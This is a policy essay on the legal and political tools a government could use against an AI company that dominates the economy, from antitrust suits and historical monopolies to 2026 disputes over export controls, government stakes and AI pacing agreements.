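Even a company that designed its own chips, trained the best model and sold the software everyone used would need data centres, which would stand on some country's land and draw power from its grid. That country's government has police and soldiers, and it can tax the company's profits or cut off its electricity. The country's courts also protect the company's property and enforce its contracts, so much of what the company owns depends on the state's cooperation.

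Governments have security reasons to act too. AI that could run most of an economy could probably also break into military networks and help design weapons, and few governments would willingly leave those abilities in private hands.

But a government that obeys its own laws needs legal grounds to act, and it has to act while it is still more powerful than the company.

### A monopoly won on merit is legal

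The main US law against monopolies is Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes it illegal to "monopolize" a market. Having a monopoly is not in itself an offence, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* explains. Since a 1966 Supreme Court decision, the government has had to prove both that a company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept it through something other than "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident."

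The reasoning is that companies compete because they hope to win. The Justice Department's 2008 report *Competition And Monopoly* quotes a judge's warning from the 1940s that the successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins." A company that wins fairly may charge whatever customers will pay. The department withdrew the report in 2009 because it considered the report too cautious about enforcement, but the court decisions behind it still stand.

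Monopoly power also has to last. Courts typically don't find it in a company with less than half of a market's sales, or in one that new competitors could soon keep in check, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department. A provider with a lead of a few months could defend itself by pointing to the rivals behind it.

A monopolist also generally does not have to help its competitors. vLex's *Supreme Court Hangs Up On A Call To Use Antitrust Law* describes a 2004 case in which a customer sued the telephone company Verizon for failing to share its network with rivals. The Supreme Court reaffirmed a monopolist's right not to aid its rivals. Verizon did have detailed duties to share its network, but they came from a 1996 telecommunications law, as the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission*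 notes.

A company could therefore take most of the steps in Davidson's scenario without violating the Sherman Act. It would break the law if it sabotaged competitors with cyberattacks, and it might break the law if it signed contracts for most of the world's chips to deny its rivals computing power. But the government might have no case against a company that came to dominate the economy without these tactics.

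### What each tool can do

| Tool | What it could do to a company with better AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust suit | End exclusive contracts, make the company share data, or split it up | The government must prove improper conduct |
| Merger control | Stop the company from buying rivals, suppliers or customers | Doesn't affect growth from the company's own profits |
| Access rules, like those for telephone networks | Make the company serve everyone on equal terms | Usually require a new law |
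| Taxation | Take part of the profits and slow the company's growth | Requires a new law, and the company may move profits abroad |
| Emergency production powers | Put the government's orders ahead of other customers' | Must serve national defence |
| Nationalisation | Give the state ownership and control | The state must pay the owners |

Merger control works best before a deal closes. Korinek and Vipra warn that a company can learn a start-up's secrets before a court undoes the purchase, and no court can reverse that. They also want regulators to examine investments and exclusive contracts, which can give a large company power over a smaller one without a merger.

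Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing rules from public utilities such as electricity. An AI provider would have to offer similar customers the same prices, and couldn't favour its own applications over those of companies that build on its model. But these rules wouldn't help if the provider didn't sell its best model at all. Korinek and Vipra therefore consider stronger measures against an AI that speeds up its own development. For example, governments could make leading companies share their research results and quickly give outsiders access to their most intelligent tools. This would help other companies catch up, but it could also give more people access to dangerous abilities.

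An AI company would be easier to break up than an oil company in one respect. Standard Oil's successors had to divide its refineries, whereas every successor to an AI company could have a full copy of the best model. The AI company's successors would still have to divide its computing power and researchers, and the one that got the most of both might pull ahead of the others.

A tax could slow the last step in Davidson's scenario. Suppose the company doubles its capital every year by reinvesting everything it produces. If the state took half of that output, the capital would double only every two years, and growing from $1 trillion to $400 trillion would take about 17 years instead of nearly nine. But if companies could deduct new investment from their taxable profits immediately, a company that reinvested everything would pay almost no tax.

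### Four monopolies in court

| Company | Government sues | Remedy | Time between them | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1906 | Break-up, ordered in May 1911 | 4.5 years | New oil companies reduce its market share |
| AT&T | November 1974 | Break-up, completed in January 1984 | 9.1 years | Competitors enter the long-distance market |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Rules on its conduct, November 2002 | 4.5 years | Netscape, the rival it had tried to exclude, loses nearly all its users |
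| Google (search) | October 2020 | Rules on its conduct and data sharing, December 2025 | 5.1 years | AI chatbots become possible competitors |

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled 90 percent of the American oil business by 1879, according to the ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911*. When an Ohio court ordered it to dissolve its trust, the company pretended to comply by selling 64 of its businesses to 20 others it still owned. Federal investigators started work in 1905 and the government sued a year later, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*. The Supreme Court ordered the break-up in 1911, 32 years after the company had reached 90 percent.

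By the time the court broke up Standard Oil, competitors such as Texaco and Gulf Oil had cut its share of refining to less than 70 percent, as the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* points out. The court split the company into 34 parts, but they still had the same shareholders, and by the end of 1913 Rockefeller's fortune had tripled to more than $900 million. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that the court was wrong, but its article also contains some of the best evidence for the break-up. Standard Oil's headquarters had dismissed a plan for large-scale use of a new refining process as foolhardy. One of the successor companies went ahead once it was independent, and the process more than doubled the petrol refiners could get from a barrel of oil.

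The government first sued AT&T in 1949 and settled in 1956 without breaking it up. By the time the second case came to trial in 1981, regulators and judges had already let customers connect other companies' telephones and let a newcomer, MCI, sell long-distance calls. The break-up separated AT&T from its local telephone companies, which had been able to charge AT&T's long-distance competitors more for connections. Local calls became more expensive, and the pieces soon began to merge again. One of them bought AT&T in 2005. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* nonetheless credits the case with opening the industry to fierce competition.

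*Decade of Antitrust Scrutiny Ends for Microsoft* (Mackie, 2011) describes a complaint that Microsoft had used its control of Windows to give its own web browser an unfair advantage over Netscape's. A judge ordered a break-up in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order, and Microsoft only had to stop certain practices. When those rules expired in May 2011, the Justice Department said that Microsoft "no longer dominates the computer industry as it did when the complaint was filed", according to *US anti-trust oversight of Microsoft ends Thursday* (2011). The department took credit for this change in *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011), but smartphones and web services, which people could use without Windows, probably contributed at least as much.

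Google's position grew stronger before the government acted. It handled 80 percent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 percent in 2020, according to the Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). By 2021 it was paying more than $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. About half of American searches went through these defaults, so competitors were short of the user data they needed to improve. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of data, an amount Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect.

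The district court banned the exclusive contracts and told Google to share some of its data and supply search results to competitors for five years. It refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default positions. The rules last six years and were due to start in mid-2026, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six-year search remedies*. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's defence: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." The Justice Department agrees with the principle but says Google won through its contracts. The appeals court will hear both sides in January 2027, more than six years after the suit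 began, according to Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*.

The judge extended the data-sharing rules to AI companies that plan to compete in search. But the Justice Department warns that Google could use its monopoly profits to defeat those companies while the case continues.

### Years in court, months in AI

The quickest of these cases took 54 months. GPT-4, which led Epoch AI's index for longer than any later model, was in first place for less than 12. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months throughout a 54-month case, it would grow by a factor of

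2^(54/4) = about 11,600

AI that could do an hour's work when the government sued could do almost six years of full-time work when the court ruled.

Slow courts do little harm when leads in AI are short-lived, because competitors would overtake the leading company before the trial began. Delay is dangerous when one company's lead keeps growing, because by the time a judge chose a remedy, the company would be very different from the one the government had sued.

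Governments have quicker tools. Companies that plan a large merger in the US must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, which gives the government time to sue. In an urgent case, a judge who finds that the government will probably win can forbid the disputed conduct until the trial ends. Export restrictions can take effect immediately, as they did for Anthropic in June 2026.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. A president could use it to secure computing power, or perhaps access to a model. But Congress has to keep renewing the act, and a company that must serve the government first can still keep growing.

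In wartime, a government can take over a whole industry within weeks. On 16 July 1918, Congress authorised President Wilson to seize the telephone network, and he took control at the end of the month. Most of the network belonged to AT&T, which the Justice Department later took more than nine years to break up. The government returned the network to its owners after a year.

A president has much less legal authority when acting without Congress. During the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that he had no power to do so.

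Congress could nationalise an AI company by law, but the Constitution requires the government to pay the owners a fair price. If a company reached the $3 trillion in yearly revenue that Amodei imagines, it might be worth $30 trillion, about as much as the US produces in a year. Nationalisation would be far cheaper early on, but few people would think it necessary then. The company's researchers could also leave after the government bought it.

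### The East India Company

Britain's East India Company came closer to being a state than any AI company has. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. After its army won control of Bengal, the Mughal emperor in 1765 granted it the right to collect taxes there. It governed millions of people, and by the early 19th century it had roughly 200,000 soldiers.

Parliament began to regulate the East India Company seriously in 1773. A famine had killed millions of people in Bengal a few years earlier, but Parliament got its chance because the company had run short of money and needed a government loan. From 1784 a government board supervised the company's rule in India. The company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped trading after 1833. The British Crown took over the government of India only in 1858, after a great rebellion and 93 years after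 the company began collecting Bengal's taxes.

Britain had the power to act sooner. Parliament could rewrite the company's charter and repeatedly did. But many of its members owned shares in the company, the Treasury received payments from it, and the people it treated worst had no vote in Britain. The case is therefore some evidence that a government may tolerate a very powerful company for a long time if the government shares in the profits and the harm falls on other people. It is poor evidence that a company can overpower its own government.

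### How powerful are the AI leaders now?

The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* (2026) compares the heads of AI companies with past American tycoons. The magazine took 11 waves of technology from the past 150 years, from railways to the internet, and chose the five people who had done most to control and spread each one. It compared their personal wealth and their companies' revenue, employment and market value at their peak, and judged how firmly they controlled those companies. It adjusted the figures for the size of the economy or population at the time, and admits that the data for many early tycoons are poor.

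Henry Ford came first. He held assets worth more than 1 percent of US GDP, his company employed about 0.15 percent of the American population in 1925, and his family owned all of it. Rockefeller was richer, at about 1.5 percent of GDP by the magazine's estimate, but employed far fewer people. Jeff Bezos of Amazon came fourth and Elon Musk eighth, mostly because of his cars and rockets. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, ranked in the bottom half. Their laboratories have relatively few workers, and none of the three has as much control as Ford had. OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023, Amodei owns only a small part of Anthropic, and Hassabis has superiors at Google.

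The ranking suggests that American governments have already curbed businessmen more powerful than these three. But it compares past tycoons at their peak with people whose industry is still young, as The Economist acknowledges. Counting employees may also become misleading, because a company whose AI did the work of ten million people could have a tiny workforce and so score low on employment just as it was becoming most powerful. And a company can dominate an economy even if no single person controls the company.

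### Escape velocity

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* turns the question of timing into a simple model. Two things matter about the company, how powerful it is and how fast it is gaining power. Two things matter about everyone it threatens, how readily they join forces and how much power they have when they do. The company reaches "escape velocity" if it passes a level of power that sustains itself before the others can recognise the threat, agree on a response and carry it out. As a formula, it escapes if

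d × log₂(T/P) < time to recognise + time to agree + time to act

where P is its power now, T is the self-sustaining level and d is the time its power takes to double.

Nobody knows how to measure T, but revenue gives a rough illustration. According to the post, Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, doubling about every 2.1 months. The rate was $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It would have to double another 6.2 times to reach $5 trillion, roughly what the US federal government takes in each year. That would take 13 months at the earlier pace, or almost three years at the third quarter's pace of 47 percent per quarter. Each of the four court cases took longer than that. But growth was already slowing sharply, and a company with as much revenue as the government would still have no army and would still owe taxes.

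The post supports the model with Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan, which expanded faster than their enemies could coordinate and lost once they slowed down. Even rivals like the United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together. On this view, a transition to superintelligence that took ten years would be much less likely to leave one company in charge than one that took three or four. One weakness of the analogy is that an invasion is obvious, while a company that grows by selling useful products may never give its opponents a clear moment to unite, and many of those opponents will be its customers.

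According to the post, early signs of a coalition against Anthropic include Meta's price cuts, large AI companies' joint support for open-weight models, and Anthropic's disputes with the US government. These may be weaker evidence than they seem, because a company that is behind has ordinary commercial reasons to cut prices and support open-weight models, even if it doesn't fear that a rival will take over the economy.

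### What could hold a government back?

A rich company can try to persuade politicians to leave it alone. AT&T spent years lobbying Congress for a law that would let it avoid a break-up, and the Senate passed such a bill in October 1981. The company settled only after an influential member of the House of Representatives made clear that the bill would probably fail there. Large companies can also aim for *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage.

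But its competitors lobby as well. An executive at Pure Oil, one of Standard Oil's main rivals, was a leading witness in the investigation before the federal suit. The Cato Institute considers this a flaw in the case, since rivals may complain about a company just because it is efficient. Rivals' involvement also helps the government stop a dominant company, because they have the knowledge and the motive to alert it. An AI company that displaced or bought most other large businesses would face fewer opponents with money to spend against it.

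Another danger is that the government comes to need the company. When the AT&T case went to trial, the Defense Department argued that a break-up would endanger military communications, and a task force from several departments recommended that President Reagan drop the suit. The suit survived largely because William Baxter, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, insisted on continuing. The US military already uses AI from the leading companies, and the escape velocity post argues that Anthropic did well in its disputes with the government because its technology was indispensable.

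The government depends less on the leading AI company when the second-best supplier is good. If OpenAI's model is nearly as good as Anthropic's, the government can switch, and the author accepts that power would then be more likely to end up with groups inside the US government and a few developers. A government can also build its own alternative, but this can take years. In the financial panic of 1907, the banker J. P. Morgan in effect acted as America's central bank. Congress created the Federal Reserve six years later, in 1913, partly to avoid relying on such a rescue again.

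Countries where the company isn't based have fewer options. They can tax its local sales, seize data centres on their territory, or impose rules such as the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to treat other businesses fairly. But they can't nationalise its headquarters or seize a model it keeps elsewhere, and the company can threaten to leave. If Anthropic defied every foreign government at once, it would put at risk only its foreign revenue, which is a little over a quarter of the total. Its own government might also take its side.

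Some of these countries have more power as suppliers than as customers. The Netherlands could block exports of ASML's machines, and Taiwan could block exports of TSMC's chips, although the US could retaliate against either. A ban would also work slowly. It would limit how much computing power the company could add, but the company could keep using the chips it already had.

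## Have government actions on AI dispersed power or concentrated it?

In 2026 the US government intervened forcefully against its own leading AI companies on national security grounds, without accusing any of them of monopolising AI. The interventions still changed who held power, because they affected who could buy the best models and on what terms.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The longest dispute began over a contract to put Claude on the Defense Department's GenAI.mil platform. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to everything except mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned the company that if it held out, he might invoke the Defense Production Act or label it a "supply chain risk", according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain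 Risk "Designation"*. Together, the threats implied both that the military needed Claude and that Claude endangered it.

Anthropic held out. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban could have ruined Anthropic, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military and almost half of Anthropic's sales go through their clouds. The Pentagon contract itself was worth at most $200 million, little more than a day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter.

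The department based its formal designations on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the first designation was "illegal and baseless". Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains that she found the department had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the second designation in September by two votes to one. The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would use the restrictions it builds into Claude to block work the military needed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore remove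 Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using it.

This sends some military business to Anthropic's competitors, which slightly disperses the AI market. It also gives the state more power over every provider, since a company that limits military use now knows it can lose all its defence work. The dispute is evidence against the escape velocity post's claim that Anthropic's technology was indispensable to the government. The Pentagon began replacing Claude within months, which would have been much harder if no other company had sold a good model.

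### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details, but officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The statement says that Anthropic had watched a demonstration of the method, which found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

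Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. It then lifted the controls, and customers began to get Fable 5 back on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports. Nineteen days is nothing beside an antitrust case. But the median model since GPT-4 has led Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so the order lasted

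19 / 49 = 39 percent

of a typical model's time at the top. The government can evidently act within the lifetime of a lead in AI. Whether it can do so sensibly is another matter. In July, thezvi, in *AI #175*, described the American system as "fully ad hoc" and complained that officials had taken down a model on 90 minutes' notice because of a misunderstanding.

OpenAI had a similar experience in June. President Trump had just signed an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily show the government their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Altman told staff officials would be "approving access customer by customer".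 Altman objected publicly, saying "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

A government that picks an AI company's customers also influences which companies win in other industries. If one bank gets a new model a month before another, it can fix its security flaws first, and the other bank has a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes a narrower power to block a model only over cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that worsens these dangers. The law would also have to guard against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

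### Five percent of OpenAI

While GPT-5.6 was waiting for wider release, news emerged that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. Altman wanted other leading developers to give the same percentage. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends to residents. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reports that the talks were at an early stage, that a deal might need an act of Congress, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own closer to half of each company. thezvi called the offer "tribute". But *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Altman first suggested the idea in early 2025, so the dispute over GPT-5.6 can't have been its origin.

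At OpenAI's valuation in March, the stake would be worth

0.05 × $852 billion = $42.6 billion

or about $125 for each American. If one company were ever worth $30 trillion, the same percentage would come to about $4,400 each. That would spread some of the profits, but it would leave control of the company where it was unless the shares carried votes.

Owning part of the industry could also make a government less willing to restrain it, as happened with the East India Company. A government that owned 5 percent of every leading laboratory would gain if the laboratories kept prices high and lose if cheap open-weight models forced prices down. The stake would add to an incentive the federal government already has, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent.

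### Chips, distillation and Chinese competitors

American export controls keep the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines from Chinese companies. Amodei considers them a major reason for the American lead in AI. In November he asked Congress to go further by cutting off remote Chinese access to data centres and acting more firmly against distillation, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He argues that a longer lead over China would let American companies develop AI more carefully.

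The same measures would weaken the American laboratories' cheapest competitors. Suppose they lengthened the lag of the best Chinese models from four months to nine, as Tom's Hardware conjectures. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, the capability gap would grow from twofold to

2^(9/4) = 4.8-fold

and customers would have no cheap alternative for more of their work. Amodei may be entirely sincere about national security, and Anthropic would still profit.

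However, the controls help American laboratories as a group. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would keep competing, and the leader's nearest rival has usually been much less than four months behind. If one of them pulled far ahead of the other two, Chinese open-weight models might be the main remaining limit on its prices, and the controls would then do far more to help it dominate.

### What competition authorities have done

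So far, competition authorities have mostly studied the AI industry rather than intervened in it. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The partnerships gave the cloud companies rights such as a share of revenue and a say in some decisions, and required the laboratories to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and for the laboratories to change supplier, but didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

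In 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began reviewing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. By April 2024 it had found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large technology companies. But in March 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't count as a merger it could review. A cloud company can apparently gain considerable influence over an AI lab without triggering merger law.

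The European Commission can give orders sooner. In January 2026 it opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act to specify how Google must let rival AI services use the Android features that its own Gemini uses, and how it must share search data with competitors, including chatbots. In February, using ordinary competition law, it told Meta that it intended to make the company readmit rival AI assistants to WhatsApp. Together with the American ruling that Google must share search data, these are the clearest attempts to disperse power in AI. They would stop a company from using its phones, search engine or messaging app to favour its own AI, but they would not restrain a company that won customers simply by having the best model.

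### Do rules protect the largest companies?

In his August argument with Amodei, Baker said that regulation inevitably concentrates power in a few chosen companies and politicians, as Xataka reports. Sacks added that rich industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want. Amodei answered that Baker was offering "a false choice" between regulating AI and distributing it widely, and that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a way to restrain companies. The Tribune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power* reports his main examples, California's SB 53 and the earlier bill SB 1047. Both exempted companies below certain levels of revenue or training spending, so the rules would slow down the leaders but not their challengers.

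New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has such a threshold. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Suppose this work costs $10 million a year, whatever the company's size.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% without an exemption, 0% with one |
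| Just over $500 million | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% |
| $68 billion (Anthropic's rate in the third quarter) | 0.015% |

A law like this is unlikely to be what keeps challengers out. A fixed cost weighs least on the largest company, but the exemption protects the companies that would suffer most, and $10 million is trivial for anyone who spends billions on training a frontier model. The law's weakness is that it relies on revenue, which is a poor guide to who leads in AI. Meta is far above the threshold because of its advertising, while a small developer with a dangerous model and few customers could be below it.

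Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls for much more than the RAISE Act requires. It proposes risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on capabilities when safety has not kept up. The speed limit might be a 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful new model could help build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026).

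How much the wait would cost a leader depends on how useful the new model is for research. If it would make research 20 percent faster, working with the old model for 90 days loses

90 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 15 days

of progress. If it would double the speed of research, the loss is 45 days. The rule would therefore slow the leader most when recursive self-improvement was strongest, which is when a growing lead would be most dangerous. A follower whose models were too weak to fall under the rule would lose nothing and could catch up by the same number of days with each generation.

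Other parts of the plan could favour the leaders. InfoCom reports that Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others will join them. A smaller laboratory that reached the same capability limit might not have 100 people to spare. Amodei also wants to test open-weight models as they approach the frontier. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its provider can switch it off, which isn't possible with downloaded weights. A cautious regulator would therefore have reason to hold open-weight models to a higher standard and might never approve the best ones, which would remove much of the competition that keeps AI prices low.

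Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want companies that obey it to be safe from lawsuits. These positions are hard to explain as self-interest, because a company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for one lenient national law and protection from liability. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees with both positions but doubts that the new rules would bind anyone who wanted to evade them. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and another that it treats as the real one. If large companies can meet the rules on paper, the rules will do little to slow them, and smaller companies that cross the threshold will still have to pay for the paperwork.

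### Would open weights spread power?

Instead of regulation, Baker proposed distributing AI as widely as possible. He noted that most of the leading laboratories, though not Anthropic, had signed Jensen Huang's open letter supporting open-weight models and urging the US government not to impose severe restrictions on frontier models. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who joined the discussion, said that AI should be open, distributed and diverse by default, and compared it to the printing press. Douglas replied that even fully open models wouldn't solve inequality if a few well-funded laboratories still had most of the computing power. Both sides had a commercial interest, since Huang's company sells the chips that open-weight models run on and Douglas's company sells closed models.

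Open weights make AI cheaper to use, as the low prices on Vercel's gateway show, but they do less to help other companies improve it. Suppose two laboratories start from the same open model with equally good researchers, but one has ten times as much computing power for experiments. On Cotra's assumptions, the larger laboratory would make discoveries about three times as fast. It would soon be ahead, and it could keep its improvements secret. To prevent this, a government would have to spread computing power as well, perhaps by building public data centres or reserving capacity for smaller laboratories.

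### Slowing down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Musk supported the call, but an agreement among rivals to slow development could be illegal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) warns that, under the Sherman Act, a court could treat such a deal as competitors restricting output or innovation. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety.

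FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few large companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Several current and former officials thought that existing law already allows companies to cooperate on safety. A 2014 policy statement, for example, lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that it doesn't settle whether companies may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

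The effect on concentration depends on who slows down. Suppose the leaders are four months ahead and work at half speed for six months. They make three months' worth of progress while an unrestricted follower makes six, so their lead shrinks to

4 + 3 − 6 = 1 month

Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei wants to help set the pace of a race his own company, Anthropic, is winning. The objection makes sense if every company has to slow down equally, because that could preserve Anthropic's lead. A slowdown that binds only the leaders would reduce its lead.

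So far the leading AI companies have mostly made voluntary promises. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up these terms partly as "police yourselves". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

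The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set industry standards, which may later become law. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and the head of AMD attended the event but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Five developers and the company that sells most of the chips could therefore draft the initial rules for everyone else. This arrangement fits Sacks's description of regulatory capture much better than the RAISE Act does, although it came from the administration he had worked for.

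Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further than slowing AI down and have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. An American ban that worked would stop an American company from dominating the economy with such AI, but it wouldn't bind developers in other countries.

### How caution can lengthen a lead

Keeping a dangerous model off the market can protect the public but also make its developer more powerful. Outsiders can't use the model in their businesses or train their own models on its outputs, while the developer's staff can still use it to write code and run experiments.

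If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a 30-day review would leave the public with a model that handles tasks

1 / 2^(1/4) = 84 percent

as long as the developer's newest model can. After a 90-day delay it would be 59 percent. The gap becomes more serious if the developer uses the hidden model to speed up its research, because the next model then arrives sooner as well. The order against Fable 5 allowed for this possibility. It barred foreign nationals from using the model, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, but it did not bar American staff.

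A safety rule can avoid this effect by restricting what a company does internally. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block the release of a dangerous model. His November proposal would also require risk assessments for internal training and use, and its waiting period would keep a company from immediately using a new model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait of its own, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. Even with a longer wait, outsiders would have to find out whether the company was secretly using the model for research, which is one reason embedded evaluators matter for competition as well as safety. thezvi reports that companies have begun to let evaluators in but have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

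Delay can also disperse power. A company that can't sell its model loses revenue, and its rivals may sign up its customers. By the time the Fable 5 order ended, many of the old customers on Vercel's gateway had found alternatives. Delay is most likely to lengthen the lead of a company with large profits or patient investors, which could bear such losses. A company that depended on sales of its newest models might have to cut its research.

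### A single national project

Taking over frontier AI would be the government's most drastic way to prevent private dominance. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Such a programme could range from large contracts with competing companies to one laboratory that pooled their researchers, chips and models.

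Merging OpenAI, Google and the other American developers would immediately create a monopoly. It would also lengthen the lead over the nearest competitor from about one month to about four without any new discovery, and export controls could hold that competitor back further. The combined laboratory would have more computing power for experiments than any of the developers had alone.

There are serious arguments for a single government project. It would have no domestic competitor to race against, so it could slow down when its models seemed unsafe. It might guard its secrets better than several companies could, and its profits could go to the public. It would also answer to a government that voters can remove, rather than to shareholders they can't.

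However, the project would give the state control of the AI on top of the army, the police and the power to make laws, which it already has. A company trying to seize control would have to overcome those institutions, while a government that wanted to abuse its power would already command most of them. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic could refuse to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance, and the military could turn to other suppliers. Under a single project, no separate company could refuse, and the government would have no other supplier if its own AI turned out to be flawed.

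Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests letting courts or a legal review panel switch off autonomous weapons, and giving anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government access to AI at least as capable as the government's. The second safeguard would be hard to provide if one state laboratory had the only frontier model, because a citizen in a dispute with the government would have to rely on AI the government had built or on a weaker model.
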